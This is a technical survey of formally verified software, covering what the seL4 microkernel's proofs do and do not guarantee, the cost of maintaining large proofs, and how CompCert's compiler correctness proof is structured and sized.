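The confidentiality theorem covers only what is in its model, which has no clock or caches. Suppose program A reads one part of memory if a bit of its secret key is 1, and another part if it is 0. Each read pushes some of program B's data out of a cache they share. B can then work out the bit by timing its own reads to see which have become slow, even though the kernel has followed its specification.

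Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor attacks disclosed in 2018, exploit the same gap. Processors carry out some instructions before they finish checking whether the program is allowed to see the results. If it isn't, they discard the results, but traces remain in the cache. With Meltdown, a program could use those traces to read the kernel's memory. No proof about the seL4 specification could have ruled this out, because the specification describes a processor without this behaviour. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* lists countermeasures for x86 processors from version 9.0.0 onwards.

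Some devices, such as network cards, can write incoming data straight into memory, and the page tables that confine programs don't confine them. A program that controls such a device could therefore make it overwrite the kernel. Many computers have a unit that restricts devices' access to memory, but the proof doesn't cover this unit in any verified configuration of seL4. Anyone who builds a system with such a device has to trust either its driver or the unproved code that manages the unit.

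Researchers at the University of New South Wales are trying to extend the proofs to timing. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) notes that even reading memory changes the processor's internal state, which ordinary memory protection ignores. Time protection would give domains separate parts of a cache where the hardware allows it, and reset the shared parts whenever the processor switches domains. The switch must also take the same time whatever the previous domain did, or how long it takes would reveal something about that domain. Trustworthy Systems has evaluated mechanisms of this kind in seL4 and is now formalising what it means for them to be correct. The result will still depend on the hardware, because the kernel can't reset a part of the processor that has no reset instruction.

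An analysis separate from the proofs produced upper limits on how long each kernel operation can take on an older Arm processor. In his 2026 overview, also titled *seL4*, Gernot Heiser explains that this analysis went out of date because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. His group has since repeated the work for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

### What the project had proved by autumn 2026

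The seL4 source code can produce many kernels, depending on the processor and the chosen features, and each proof applies to particular configurations. The table combines the list of verified configurations with later announcements in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. "No" means the project lists no finished proof.

| Configuration | Functional correctness of the C code | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
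|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm with floating point (i.MX8M Mini) | yes | no | no | no |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm with virtual machines | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes, without the fast path | yes | yes | project pages differ |
| 64-bit x86 | yes, without the fast path | no | no | no |
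| Real-time version, 64-bit RISC-V | yes | no | no | no |
| Real-time version, 32-bit Arm | design only | no | no | no |
| Real-time version, 64-bit Arm | in progress | no | no | no |
| Several cores under one kernel | no | no | no | no |

The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm is new in 2026. It matters in practice because the 64-bit configuration supports virtual machines and floating-point arithmetic, which the Sabre Lite configuration lacks. The proof covers only the C code, so the chain of proofs down to machine code is complete only on the older 32-bit processor.

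The real-time version, called MCS for "mixed-criticality systems", can limit each task's processor time. In Heiser's example, a network driver may run for 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves the rest for a safety-critical control loop. In March 2026 he described this version as unverified and expected the proof to be finished in 2027. The proof for RISC-V was complete by July 2026, but the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* still schedules the remaining work on the C code for the third quarter of 2027.

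Verification of multicore systems is further from completion. The 2014 account mentions an experimental x86 version with a formal argument that carried over large parts of the single-core proof, but the project doesn't list that version as verified. The current plan is a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. This keeps each copy close to the single-core program that the existing proof covers. The roadmap schedules the work to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

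Proof support for particular computers has improved faster. The seL4 Foundation's *sel4 verification*, a presentation at the project's 2024 summit, counted 18 verified configurations out of 32. By November 2025, every supported Arm platform had a verified configuration, according to the foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025). On RISC-V, the foundation's *Supported platforms* lists one for only a single board, the HiFive Unleashed. Even on a supported board, a developer who turns on an unproved feature, such as a second core under the same kernel, is no longer running a verified configuration.

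It is hard to tell how much of the seL4 in use is verified. Heiser reports that it runs in NIO electric cars, beginning with a model launched in 2024, in aircraft communication equipment and in national security systems, but he doesn't say which configurations these use. The proofs don't cover any that share one kernel between several cores or run virtual machines on x86.

### Defects in the unproved parts

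The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009, despite hundreds of tests for every code change and more than a decade of deployment. In that time, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code within verified configurations, including the boot code and places where the hardware or compiler didn't behave as assumed. They found others in configurations without proofs, though fewer than they would expect in ordinary software.

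Recent releases show how serious such defects can be:

- The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixes a crash caused by a null pointer. It affected multicore Arm systems with virtual machines, a configuration that had no proof and little testing but that people generally assumed to work.
- Version 14.0.0 fixes faulty record-keeping for virtual processors on x86, which a program with the right capabilities could use to crash the whole system. The fault had been present since version 4.0.0. An engineer at Neutrality, a company building a hosting platform on seL4, reported and fixed it.
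- Version 16.0.0 fixes a fault on x86 that let a malicious virtual machine, working with the program that manages it, run any code it liked inside the kernel. This defeats all isolation.

Version 16.0.0 also fixes two faults that affected verified configurations. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough authority could crash the system by mapping a page of memory, removing the page table that made it reachable, and then asking the kernel to clean the cache for that page. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still mapped, so the cache operation failed inside the kernel. Every earlier release had this fault. On Arm configurations with virtual machines, the kernel didn't save and restore one register correctly, so a thread running an operating system in a virtual machine could overwrite a value that another such thread was about to read.

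The project classes both faults as failures of assumptions, since the proofs assume that cache operations and register switching work correctly. A claim of zero defects in verified code can therefore be true even though a program could crash the kernel. The classification is less clear-cut for the cache fault, because the kernel should have made the missing check. The proof could not show that the check was needed because it assumed that the cache operation would always succeed. Well-designed systems were at less risk than the word "crash" suggests, because the project's two standard frameworks for building systems don't give components the capabilities that the attack needs.

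Proving further properties also uncovers errors. Two people working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm independently found that the kernel could undo a change to a virtual processor's timer registers. The real-time version had been available in the main releases since version 11.0.0, but its proofs exposed several of the issues fixed in version 16.0.0.

After these discoveries, the developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover, in both unverified and verified configurations. According to *seL4 News*, version 17.0.0 fixes issues from that audit. The seL4 Foundation credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of them.

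### Attempts to break in

The best-known field test of seL4 was part of HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. One HACMS project rebuilt the software of several uncrewed aircraft, including a Boeing helicopter, around seL4. A red team, a group of security specialists hired to attack the system, started with full control of a Linux virtual machine on the helicopter's mission computer and tried to get into the rest of the aircraft's software, but failed. Because the team didn't have to break into Linux first, the exercise tested isolation directly.

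The exercise can't show how much of the protection came from the proof, because the engineers had also divided the software into separate components and rewritten critical parts, and nobody attacked the same design on an unverified microkernel. The result also applies only to the attacks that one team tried in a limited time. DARPA later invited a wider group to try at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference. Heiser reports that no one compromised the seL4-based system, but he doesn't say how many people tried or for how long.

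## How proof cost grows with size, change and new processors

A proof covers one version of a program. Each time the developers change verified seL4 code, someone has to repair the parts of the proof that the change breaks. The seL4 team has done this since 2009, and its records are among the few that show how much work it takes to keep a large proof up to date.

### Growth since 2009

The seL4 proof had 200,000 lines when the team finished it in 2009. By 2014, Klein and colleagues counted 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. Trustworthy Systems gives about 500,000 for all proof files in 2015, and *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) puts the total at more than 600,000. The team had not yet finished its proofs for RISC-V, 64-bit Arm and the real-time version, so the total in 2026 is almost certainly larger.

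Between 2009 and 2017 the C code grew only from 8,700 lines to about 10,000. The ratio of total proof to total code rose from 23 to 1 to about 60 to 1. C had not become harder to verify. The team had proved more about the kernel, and for more processors. The main additions up to 2014 took about 8.5 person-years:

| Addition | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Fast path for messages | 5 |
| Integrity | 7.4 |
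| Confidentiality | 40.7 |
| A description of the kernel in terms of capabilities, with a proof linking it to the abstract specification | 24.4 |
| Check of the machine code | about 24 |

Half the effort on confidentiality went into changing earlier work. The team spent 18.5 person-months revising the abstract specification to remove choices that could hide a leak, and updating the existing proofs to match. Changing the scheduler took another 1.8 person-months.

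An automated system rechecks the proofs after every change and identifies the parts that no longer work. Developers usually try a change in an experimental copy of the kernel first. The team must repair the proofs if the change moves into the main version, so the developers discuss it with the proof engineers before moving it. As a result, verified code can lag behind the fastest code. Verifying the fast path exposed a few errors in unusual cases, and the extra checks that fixed them slowed it from 224 processor cycles to 259. Further work brought the verified version down to 227 cycles by 2014, when the best unverified version took 188.

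None of these accounts says how many people maintain the proofs.

### What individual changes cost

Klein and colleagues had no general formula for the cost of repairing a proof, but they recorded the effort for several changes:

| Change | Building it | Updating the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| System call that combines existing calls | 1 day | under 0.25 person-months |
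| Scheduler redesign | not given | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | not given | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

Local optimisations leave the kernel's observable behaviour unchanged, and verifying them took effort roughly proportional to their size. In one case, the invariants showed that most of a 20-line optimisation was unnecessary and that one line was enough.

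The combined system call performs a short, fixed sequence of existing calls as a single step. If each call preserves an invariant, the sequence does too, which probably explains why the proof needed only about a week of work.

The team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces while the original proof was still under way. This much larger addition changed 12% of the existing Haskell code and added another 37%. Updating the proof took 32% of the time the team had spent on verification up to that point. The old invariants needed only minor adjustments, but the new code required many new invariants, and the team had to show that every kernel operation preserves them.

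Adding reply capabilities changed less than 5% of the code. When one program calls another and waits for an answer, the kernel gives the receiver a reply capability along with the message. The receiver can use it to reply once, and the kernel then deletes it. Creating and deleting capabilities is safe only under many conditions, and the kernel had previously restricted both operations carefully. Reply capabilities made both happen during message delivery, so the team had to prove the conditions on many new paths through the code, and some turned out to be false. For each false condition, the team had to either write a special-case proof or change an existing invariant and prove it again for the whole kernel.

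Klein and colleagues put the proof effort for reply capabilities at about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. This implies an original effort of about 6 person-years, so the percentage can't refer to the full 20.5 person-years. The team added reply capabilities after finishing the first refinement, and the 17% probably refers to the work on that proof up to then. Relative to the amount of code affected, reply capabilities took at least five times as much effort as the page-table work.

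### Why invariants predict cost better than lines

Suppose a kernel has 100 operations and 150 invariants. Its proof needs 15,000 small results to show that each operation preserves each invariant. Most are easy because the operation doesn't touch the data that the invariant describes. The amount of proof work a change requires has little to do with how many lines of code it alters. A programmer who rewrites one operation without changing its effect only has to show that the new code does the same as the old, and can reuse everything else. A new operation adds 150 results, and a new invariant adds 100. Changing an invariant means proving its 100 results again and repairing every other proof that relied on the old version.

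Two changes to seL4's scheduler illustrate how proof effort depends on how much of the kernel a change affects. The kernel used to leave a waiting thread in the queue of threads ready to run, in case it woke up soon. The scheduler later had to remove all such threads, which could take a long time. The redesign introduced the invariant that every thread in the queue must be able to run, which affects almost every part of the kernel that interacts with the scheduler, including message delivery. The individual code changes were small, but the proof took 9 person-months. The team also added a table of bits that speeds up the search for the thread with the highest priority. Klein and colleagues had not yet verified this change in 2014 but expected the proof to be straightforward because the change affected only a small area.

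Adding a new kind of capability can also require changes across several parts of the proof. In July 2025, developers added proofs for a capability that sends software-generated interrupts on Arm. The history of the seL4 proof repository shows related updates to the integrity proofs, the confidentiality proofs and the capability-level description, all within a day.

These cases come from one kernel and one team, and Klein and colleagues didn't count the proofs that each change broke. The cases can help a manager judge which of two changes will take more work, but not how much work either will take. Even that comparison requires someone who knows the proof well to work out in advance which invariants each change will affect. With reply capabilities, the team didn't discover some of the false conditions until it tried to prove them.

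Verifying a modified version of seL4 was usually easier than verifying the original, and none of the recorded changes took as much work as the original proof. Developers also rarely have to fix implementation bugs in verified code, which removes one common reason to change it. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis saw no reason to expect that verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original (quoted in Donaldson, 2026). They were right about some modifications, since reply capabilities show that a small change to the code can still require a year of proof work.

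### New processors

A port to a new processor replaces the code for page tables, interrupts and registers but keeps much of the rest of the kernel. The project's accounts include dates for these ports but not the effort in person-years. The closest figure is the 1.5 to 2 person-years spent adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces to the original proof. A later port should take less work because it can copy the structure of an existing proof, but it also has to cover the C code, which that figure may not include.

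Funding has affected the order in which processors got proofs. Heiser (2019), in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, listed the correctness proof for 64-bit x86 as done, the RISC-V proof as due by the end of that year, and the 64-bit Arm proof as unfunded. 64-bit Arm has since gained security proofs that x86 still lacks.

The same table gave the end of 2019 as the date for the real-time version on both 32-bit Arm and RISC-V. Only the RISC-V proof is complete, and it was finished in 2026, more than six years late. The delay shows that even an experienced team can badly misjudge when a proof will be ready, but it doesn't show how much work the proof took, since money may have been short.

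The maintainers are also reorganising the proofs to make ports easier. In July 2025 they were still separating the processor-specific parts of the refinement proofs from the parts all processors share.

### Statistics on lemmas and effort

Staples, Kolanski and other researchers connected with the seL4 project (2013) looked for measurements that could predict the effort a proof requires. They compared the specification and code of individual seL4 system calls and other kernel functions available to programs. Lines of C rose in proportion to lines of specification, with correlations of 0.92 for the abstract specification and 0.95 for the executable one. Function points, a standard measure of how much a program does for its users, predicted code size poorly. They counted all the code that each call uses, including code shared with other calls, so the data points are not independent and the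 correlations may be inflated.

Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) compared lines of proof with person-weeks of effort in nine projects connected with seL4. The relation was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.91, meaning that the line accounted for 91% of the variation. Across 24 individual contributions, measured by the lines each person changed, R² was 0.93. The two fitted lines had very different slopes, so a manager can't use one in place of the other. All nine projects came from one research group, and the figures for individual contributions relied on self-reported time.

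Effort therefore depends largely on the length of the proof, which nobody knows at the start. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues tried to predict that length from the statement to be proved. They examined 15,018 lemmas, or proved statements, from six collections with about 215,000 lines of proof. Four collections came from seL4 and two from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs.

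The size of a statement is the number of definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly. For example, the count for a lemma that `remove` preserves the list invariant includes `remove`, the invariant, and every definition used within those two. The size of a proof includes the lines of every lemma it relies on. In each collection, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. The fit was very good for seL4's abstract invariants (R² = 0.94).

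That result depends on the researchers leaving out definitions that a statement mentions but whose content the proof never uses. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on JinjaThreads, a large formal model of a dialect of Java, and found an R² of 0.35 without this adjustment and 0.71 with it. Only a finished proof shows exactly which definitions it needed. Klein and colleagues argued in 2017 that an experienced engineer could remove the obviously irrelevant ones beforehand, but they didn't report testing this.

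The curve also differs greatly between projects. For a statement of adjusted size *s*, the fit for JinjaThreads is

lines of proof ≈ 0.12*s*² + 16.5*s* + 283.

At *s* = 50, the JinjaThreads formula gives about 1,400 lines, while the equivalent formula for a collection of algebra proofs gives about 6,700. Doubling *s* to 100 in the JinjaThreads formula gives about 3,100 lines, or 2.2 times as many. The increase is less than fourfold because the squared term doesn't yet dominate.

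Blanchette and colleagues then tested the whole archive, which had 215 articles in April 2015. About half had an R² below 0.5 or too few lemmas to fit a curve, and only 50 had an R² above 0.7. The best fits were mainly for software verification, but even among those the coefficient of *s*² ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. They concluded that statement size alone can't predict proof size. Better tools can also change the curve. Matichuk's *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018) showed that letting proof authors write their own automatic procedures shortened proofs from the seL4 project.

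The relation fitted to individual lemmas may not hold for whole systems. The lemma study measured size in definitions, while the other studies used lines of specification, and nobody had shown that the two measures match. In 2017, Klein and colleagues listed this among the obstacles to a predictive model. seL4's own growth is also evidence against a simple square law. If effort grew with the square of program size, adding 37% to the Haskell code would have required about 88% more work, but the team recorded 32%. The earlier effort may have included tools and training that the team didn't need to repeat, so this one case doesn't rule out a square law. All of these studies also describe finished proofs, so they provide little evidence about the risk of failure. The Verisoft-XT team, for example, set out to prove Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor correct, but eventually gave up and verified a small,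 idealised hypervisor instead.

### Comparison with other verified systems

Gernot Heiser argues in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) that proof-to-code ratios mean very little, because the same code can have a weak or a strong specification. For example, if the specification of a sorting function requires only a list of the right length in increasing order, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. Requiring every output number to occur in the input rules that function out, but still allows one that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. A complete specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each stronger requirement needs more proof for the same code.

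Heiser therefore published specification sizes as well. All line counts below are in thousands:

| System | Style of proof | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | automatic | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

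CertiKOS is a kernel whose proof covers concurrency, SeKVM is a hypervisor, and Ironclad is a set of verified applications. The CertiKOS and SeKVM proofs were written interactively with proof assistants, while Ironclad's programmers added specifications and hints to the code and an automatic solver searched for the rest of the proof.

seL4 has the highest ratio of proof to code, but CertiKOS has the highest ratio of proof to specification. As a designer of seL4, Heiser has an interest in a comparison that makes its proof look efficient. Still, his objection to the usual ratio is sound. His extension of the quadratic relation from lemmas to whole systems is less convincing. CertiKOS has a shorter specification than SeKVM but a proof four times as long, so something other than specification size must matter a great deal. Concurrency may be part of the reason.

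Heiser also uses the quadratic relation to explain the value of dividing a system into parts. If proof cost grows with the square of specification size, each of four equal parts costs a sixteenth as much as the whole, and all four together cost a quarter. He calls this vastly oversimplified, since the parts would have longer specifications in total and would also need a proof that they work together. He also doubts that dividing seL4 would help, because almost everything in it depends on everything else.

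BilbyFs, a file system, shows how ratios can vary within one program. Its developers wrote it in Cogent, a restricted language whose compiler produces C code along with a proof that the C matches the Cogent program. People then only have to reason about the Cogent version. Heiser gave these figures for the parts that people had proved by hand, with seL4 for comparison:

| Part | Person-months | Lines of proof | Lines of code | Proof ÷ code | Proof lines per person-month |
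|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library shared by two operations | 9.25 | 13,000 | 1,350 | 10 | 1,400 |
| Writing pending changes to storage | 3.75 | 5,700 | 300 | 19 | 1,500 |
| Looking up a file's record | 1 | 1,800 | 200 | 9 | 1,800 |
| seL4 | 144 | 180,000 | 8,700 | 21 | 1,250 |

The ratio of proof to code varies by more than a factor of two, while proof lines written per month vary much less. This supports the finding by Staples and colleagues that effort grows with proof length. It also suggests that how much proof the code will need is harder to estimate than how fast people will write it. CakeML, a functional language with a verified compiler, goes further than Cogent. Its tools can translate a function defined in logic into CakeML, compile it to machine code, and automatically produce correctness proofs for both steps.

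Design choices can also reduce the effort of proof, but they sometimes make the system slower. In the 1970s, a team at UCLA spent 5 person-years verifying a secure version of Unix, and finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs about the code. The simplifications that made the proof feasible also made the kernel about ten times slower.

Automatic solvers save work at the start but can make later changes harder. Donaldson describes how renaming a variable or reordering statements can cause a solver to fail on a proof it previously completed. Amazon Web Services has had this problem in production projects written in Dafny, the language Ironclad uses. Engineers on its verified authorisation engine reported that the problem grew with the size of the code until it delayed deployments.

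## The CompCert proof of correct compilation

In 2009 the CompCert proof had about 5 lines for each line of the compiler, while seL4's two refinement proofs had 22 for each verified line of C. Most of this gap comes from what a compiler does and how Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote CompCert, and only a little from different ways of counting.

### The theorem and its two conditions

The theorem relates a source program S to its compiled code C. It concerns a program's observable behaviour B, which records whether the program ends, runs forever or "goes wrong", along with its input and output on the way. A program goes wrong when it does something that the C language leaves undefined, such as dividing an integer by zero. S ⇓ B means that S can behave as B, and Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error. Wrong is the set of behaviours that go wrong.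 Leroy proved in 2009 that, for all S, C and B ∉ Wrong,

Comp(S) = OK(C) ∧ S ⇓ B ⇒ C ⇓ B.

If compilation succeeds and the source program S can have behaviour B without going wrong, the compiled code C can have behaviour B too. This alone would let C have other, unwanted behaviours. Leroy excluded them by separately proving that the assembly language is deterministic, meaning that a program always behaves the same way when its surroundings respond the same way, so if C can have behaviour B, it can't do anything else. Users can therefore rely on C to do only what S allows, provided that S never goes wrong and compilation succeeds.

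The condition that S never goes wrong matters in practice. In an example from AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*, a description of the compiler by the company that markets it, a program declares an array of two elements and then writes to a third element. The write may land in unused memory and do no harm. It may also overwrite the function's return address, making the processor jump to an unpredictable location. If the program never uses the array again, CompCert can delete the write, and the program ends normally. The theorem permits all three outcomes. Without the condition on S, the compiler could not remove even a division whose result is never used, because removing it might prevent a crash and so change the program's behavior.

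The current theorem is somewhat stronger. The CompCert manual states that the compiled code must "improve on" a behaviour that the source allows. If a program prints a line and then divides by zero, the compiled code must still print the line, but the theorem does not restrict what it does next. The new wording also covers source programs with several permitted behaviours. For example, C often allows several orders for evaluating the parts of an expression, and the compiler may pick any of them.

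The other condition is that compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem. Leroy accepts this and relies on testing to show that CompCert compiles the programs people care about. The compiler does have to reject some programs. The 2009 version, for example, reported an error if a function needed 2³¹ or more assembly instructions, because it could not have addressed them all.

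CompCert's theorem rules out compiled code that prints 11 when the source program prints 7. Leroy could have aimed for a weaker theorem, that compiled code meets a given specification whenever the source does. The weaker theorem would allow this change if the specification were "print a prime number", because both programs satisfy it. CompCert's theorem also doesn't depend on what any particular program is for, so Leroy's group could prove it once for all programs.

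### One simulation for each pass

CompCert translates C into assembly in 15 passes, through 8 intermediate languages that are progressively closer to assembly. One early pass replaces C's loops with a single kind of infinite loop and explicit exits. A later pass lays out each function's data on the stack. The theorem covers these passes, but not the assembler and linker that run afterwards.

Each pass has its own proof, and joining them is easy. If one pass preserves behaviour from language 1 to language 2, and the next from language 2 to language 3, running both preserves it from language 1 to language 3. If either pass reports an error, the whole compilation does too. The individual proofs were harder. Leroy found that many non-optimising translations that compiler textbooks treat as obvious were surprisingly tricky to prove correct.

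These proofs use simulation, which relates states of the program before the pass to states of the program after it. Each proof must show that if two states are related and the original program takes a step, the transformed program takes a step with the same output, if any, and the two new states are also related. Repeating this argument covers a run of any length. The relation must also connect the starting states, and it may connect final states only if their exit codes agree.

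seL4's simulation runs in the opposite direction, from a step of the code to a matching step of the specification. For a compiler, it is easier to start from the source. One source operation often becomes several machine instructions, and the definition of the pass determines which ones. A proof that started from the machine code would also have to deal with states halfway through such a sequence, which correspond to no state of the source program.

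Many passes need a looser square, in which one step of the original program matches several steps of the transformed one, or none. If a pass deletes do-nothing instructions and the source contains an endless loop of them, every source step in the loop matches zero compiled steps. The squares would then hold even if the compiled code had stopped while the source ran forever. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) prevents this with a measure that must decrease whenever the original program takes a step and the transformed one doesn't. Here the measure could be the number of do-nothing instructions left before the next real one. A whole number can't decrease forever, so the transformed program must eventually take a step. The endless loop has no next real instruction, so the measure has no value, and the proof fails unless the pass keeps at least one instruction of the loop.

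### Register allocation: an unproved search and a proved checker

Halfway through compilation, a program may use any number of temporary variables. A processor has only a small number of registers, the fast storage locations in which it does its arithmetic. Register allocation gives each variable a register, or a slower place in memory if no register is free. Two variables can share a register if the program never needs both values at once. Take a function with inputs `x` and `y`:

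```
1   a = x + y
2   b = a * 2
3   c = x - 1
4   return b + c
```

A variable is live at a point in the program if the program may still read its current value. CompCert works out which variables are live at each point, then builds a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two that must not share a register. Here `x` and `y` are live at the start, `a` and `x` after line 1, `b` and `x` after line 2, and `b` and `c` after line 3, so the graph has the edges x–y, a–x, b–x and b–c. CompCert then assigns registers by colouring the graph so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Two colours are enough for these five variables, so `x` and `c` go into register R1, and `y`, `a` and `b` go into R2.

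Finding a good colouring of a large graph is a hard search problem. The 2009 compiler used a heuristic by George and Appel, which Leroy wrote as ordinary code in Caml, a functional language, without any proof. A small checker, which he wrote in Rocq and proved correct, then confirms three things:

- no edge joins two variables in the same location;
- no variable is in a register it has to avoid, for example because a function call would overwrite it;
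- each variable is in a location of the right kind, integer or floating-point.

If the heuristic put `c` into R2, line 3 would overwrite `b`. The checker would find that the edge b–c connects two variables assigned to R2, and CompCert would stop with an error. A bug in the heuristic can make compilation fail or the compiled program run slowly, but it can't lead to wrong code.

The checker is much easier to prove correct than the search heuristic. It compares two locations for each edge, and the proof only has to show that any colouring it accepts meets all the conditions. A proof of the heuristic would have to follow a long series of decisions, such as which variables to merge and which to move to memory, each of which changes the graph for the next. That proof would also need repair after every improvement to the heuristic. The checker's proof makes no assumption about where the colouring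 came from, so programmers can rewrite the heuristic without changing the proof.

The rest of the proof for this pass is a simulation in which each step of the program before the pass matches exactly one step of the program after it. The relation between their states requires a variable to equal the contents of its register only while the variable is live. It can't require this of every variable, because after line 2, R2 holds `b` and the value of `a`, which is no longer live, is gone.

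In 2009, CompCert's register allocation pass had 303 lines of verified code, 544 lines of unverified Caml, and 1,729 lines of lemma statements, proof scripts and related commands. The compiler's back end, which includes this pass, averaged about 5 lines of proof per line of verified code. At that rate, verifying the Caml code would have added roughly 2,800 lines of proof, and probably more because the algorithm is intricate.

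This method is translation validation with a validator that has itself been proved correct. The tool that checks seL4's machine code has not been proved correct. Leroy found validators most effective for advanced optimisations and less so for simple translations, which his group proved correct directly. If the check on an optimisation fails, the compiler can keep the unoptimised code.

The CompCert project's news page lists a new register allocator in June 2013, which also relies on checking the result afterwards. The current checker compares the program before and after allocation, so more of the pass can remain unproved.

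### Size and effort

Leroy reported 42,000 lines of Rocq for the whole compiler in 2009, without comments and blank lines, and about three person-years of work:

| Part | Share | Approximate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler code | 14% | 5,900 |
| Semantics of the languages | 10% | 4,200 |
| Correctness proof | 76% | 31,900 |

Dividing 76 by 14 gives 5.4 lines of proof for each line of compiler. The ratio is 6.1 if the semantics count as part of the verification. The back-end paper gives "about 6 times" on this basis, for 37,000 lines and two person-years. Counting only the back end's proof scripts, without the lemma statements, gives a ratio of 3.1.

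The 42,000 lines, which include the compiler itself, work out to 14,000 per person-year. The seL4 team wrote its refinement proofs at a similar or somewhat higher rate, so CompCert took less effort mainly because its proof was shorter.

AbsInt later reported that the proof was 100,000 lines long and took six person-years, or about 17,000 lines per person-year. AbsInt doesn't say how many of those lines are compiler code, so the ratio of proof to code can't be compared with the one from 2009.

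The latest CompCert release on the project's news page is version 3.17, from February 2026. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) count 149,038 lines of Rocq in the 154 modules behind CompCert's 64-bit x86 compiler. The count includes a floating-point arithmetic library but excludes the code generators for other processors, so the full release is larger. They don't report how much effort the Rocq development took. They also used AI coding agents to port these modules to Lean, another proof assistant. The Lean version proves the same guarantee in 391,963 lines, including comments and blank lines.

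### Why the ratio is lower than seL4's

The table sets the 2009 figures for the two projects side by side:

| Lines counted as proof | Lines counted as program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, everything | verified C | 27 |
| seL4, both refinement proofs | verified C | 22 |
| seL4, first refinement proof only | Haskell prototype | 19 |
| CompCert, proof and semantics | compiler code in Rocq | 6 |
| CompCert, proof only | compiler code in Rocq | 5 |

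The drop from 27 to 22 and the difference between 5 and 6 for CompCert come only from different ways of counting. After both adjustments, seL4 still has nearly four times as much proof per line as CompCert.

Some of the remaining gap reflects what the teams proved. Leroy's group wrote the compiler as functions in Rocq's language, so they could reason about it directly. Rocq then translated it automatically into Caml. The seL4 team wrote its kernel in C by hand and needed 55,000 lines of proof to connect that code to a functional version. Without this step, seL4's ratio is 19 to 1, measured against the Haskell prototype. That proof also provides assurance that CompCert lacks, because CompCert's users have to trust the automatic translation.

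The ratio of 19 is still more than three times CompCert's, even though this comparison is between two functional programs. The most likely reason is invariants, which took 80% of the effort on seL4's first refinement. The published figures don't show whether the lines of proof divide in the same way, but if they do, the other 20% is about 22,000 lines, or 4 for each line of Haskell. That is close to CompCert's ratio, which includes all the invariants CompCert needed.

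CompCert needs fewer invariants than seL4 because its passes don't share mutable state. A kernel's operations all work on the same memory, so each can break an invariant that others rely on. A compiler pass takes one program, returns another and changes nothing else. Many textbook compiler algorithms update data in place, so Leroy's group rewrote them to use balanced trees, in which an update produces a new tree and leaves the old one intact.

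One pass builds a graph step by step, with numbered nodes that hold a function's instructions. Its proof needs two invariants: nodes with unused numbers are empty, and later steps never alter an instruction already in place. Leroy built both invariants into the data types, so he had to prove them only for a few basic operations instead of the whole pass.

Because the passes are separate, the total proof effort is the sum of the effort for each pass. A typical pass took 1,500 to 3,000 lines for its specification and proof, and an intermediate language took 300 to 600. Adding a pass doesn't require changes to the other passes' proofs, whereas adding reply capabilities to seL4 meant revising proofs across the kernel. The passes are not fully independent, though, since they all rely on the same memory model. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021)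 also warns that long proofs can require more work whenever there is a new version of Rocq or a new processor.

Some code generators need more proof per line of code than CompCert. *SafeJIT* (2026) verifies a just-in-time compiler, which produces machine code while a program is running. The compiler's 6,500 lines of C took about 485,000 lines of Lean to verify, a ratio of 75 to 1, or 64 to 1 without generated text. The use of C explains only part of the difference from CompCert, because the proof covers machine code on two processors and Lean proofs may be longer than Rocq ones.

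### Speed of the compiled code

In 2009, Leroy compared CompCert with GCC 4.0.1 on 17 programs his group had chosen, running on a PowerPC processor. CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. On average, it was 7% slower than GCC's code at optimisation level 1 and 12% slower than at level 2. Results varied widely between programs. Compared with GCC's level 2 code, CompCert's took about 54% longer to encrypt data with the AES cipher, but 30% less time to run a virtual machine. For this comparison, Leroy let CompCert use combined multiply-and-add instructions, which it did not normally use because they can give slightly different results from separate multiplication and addition.

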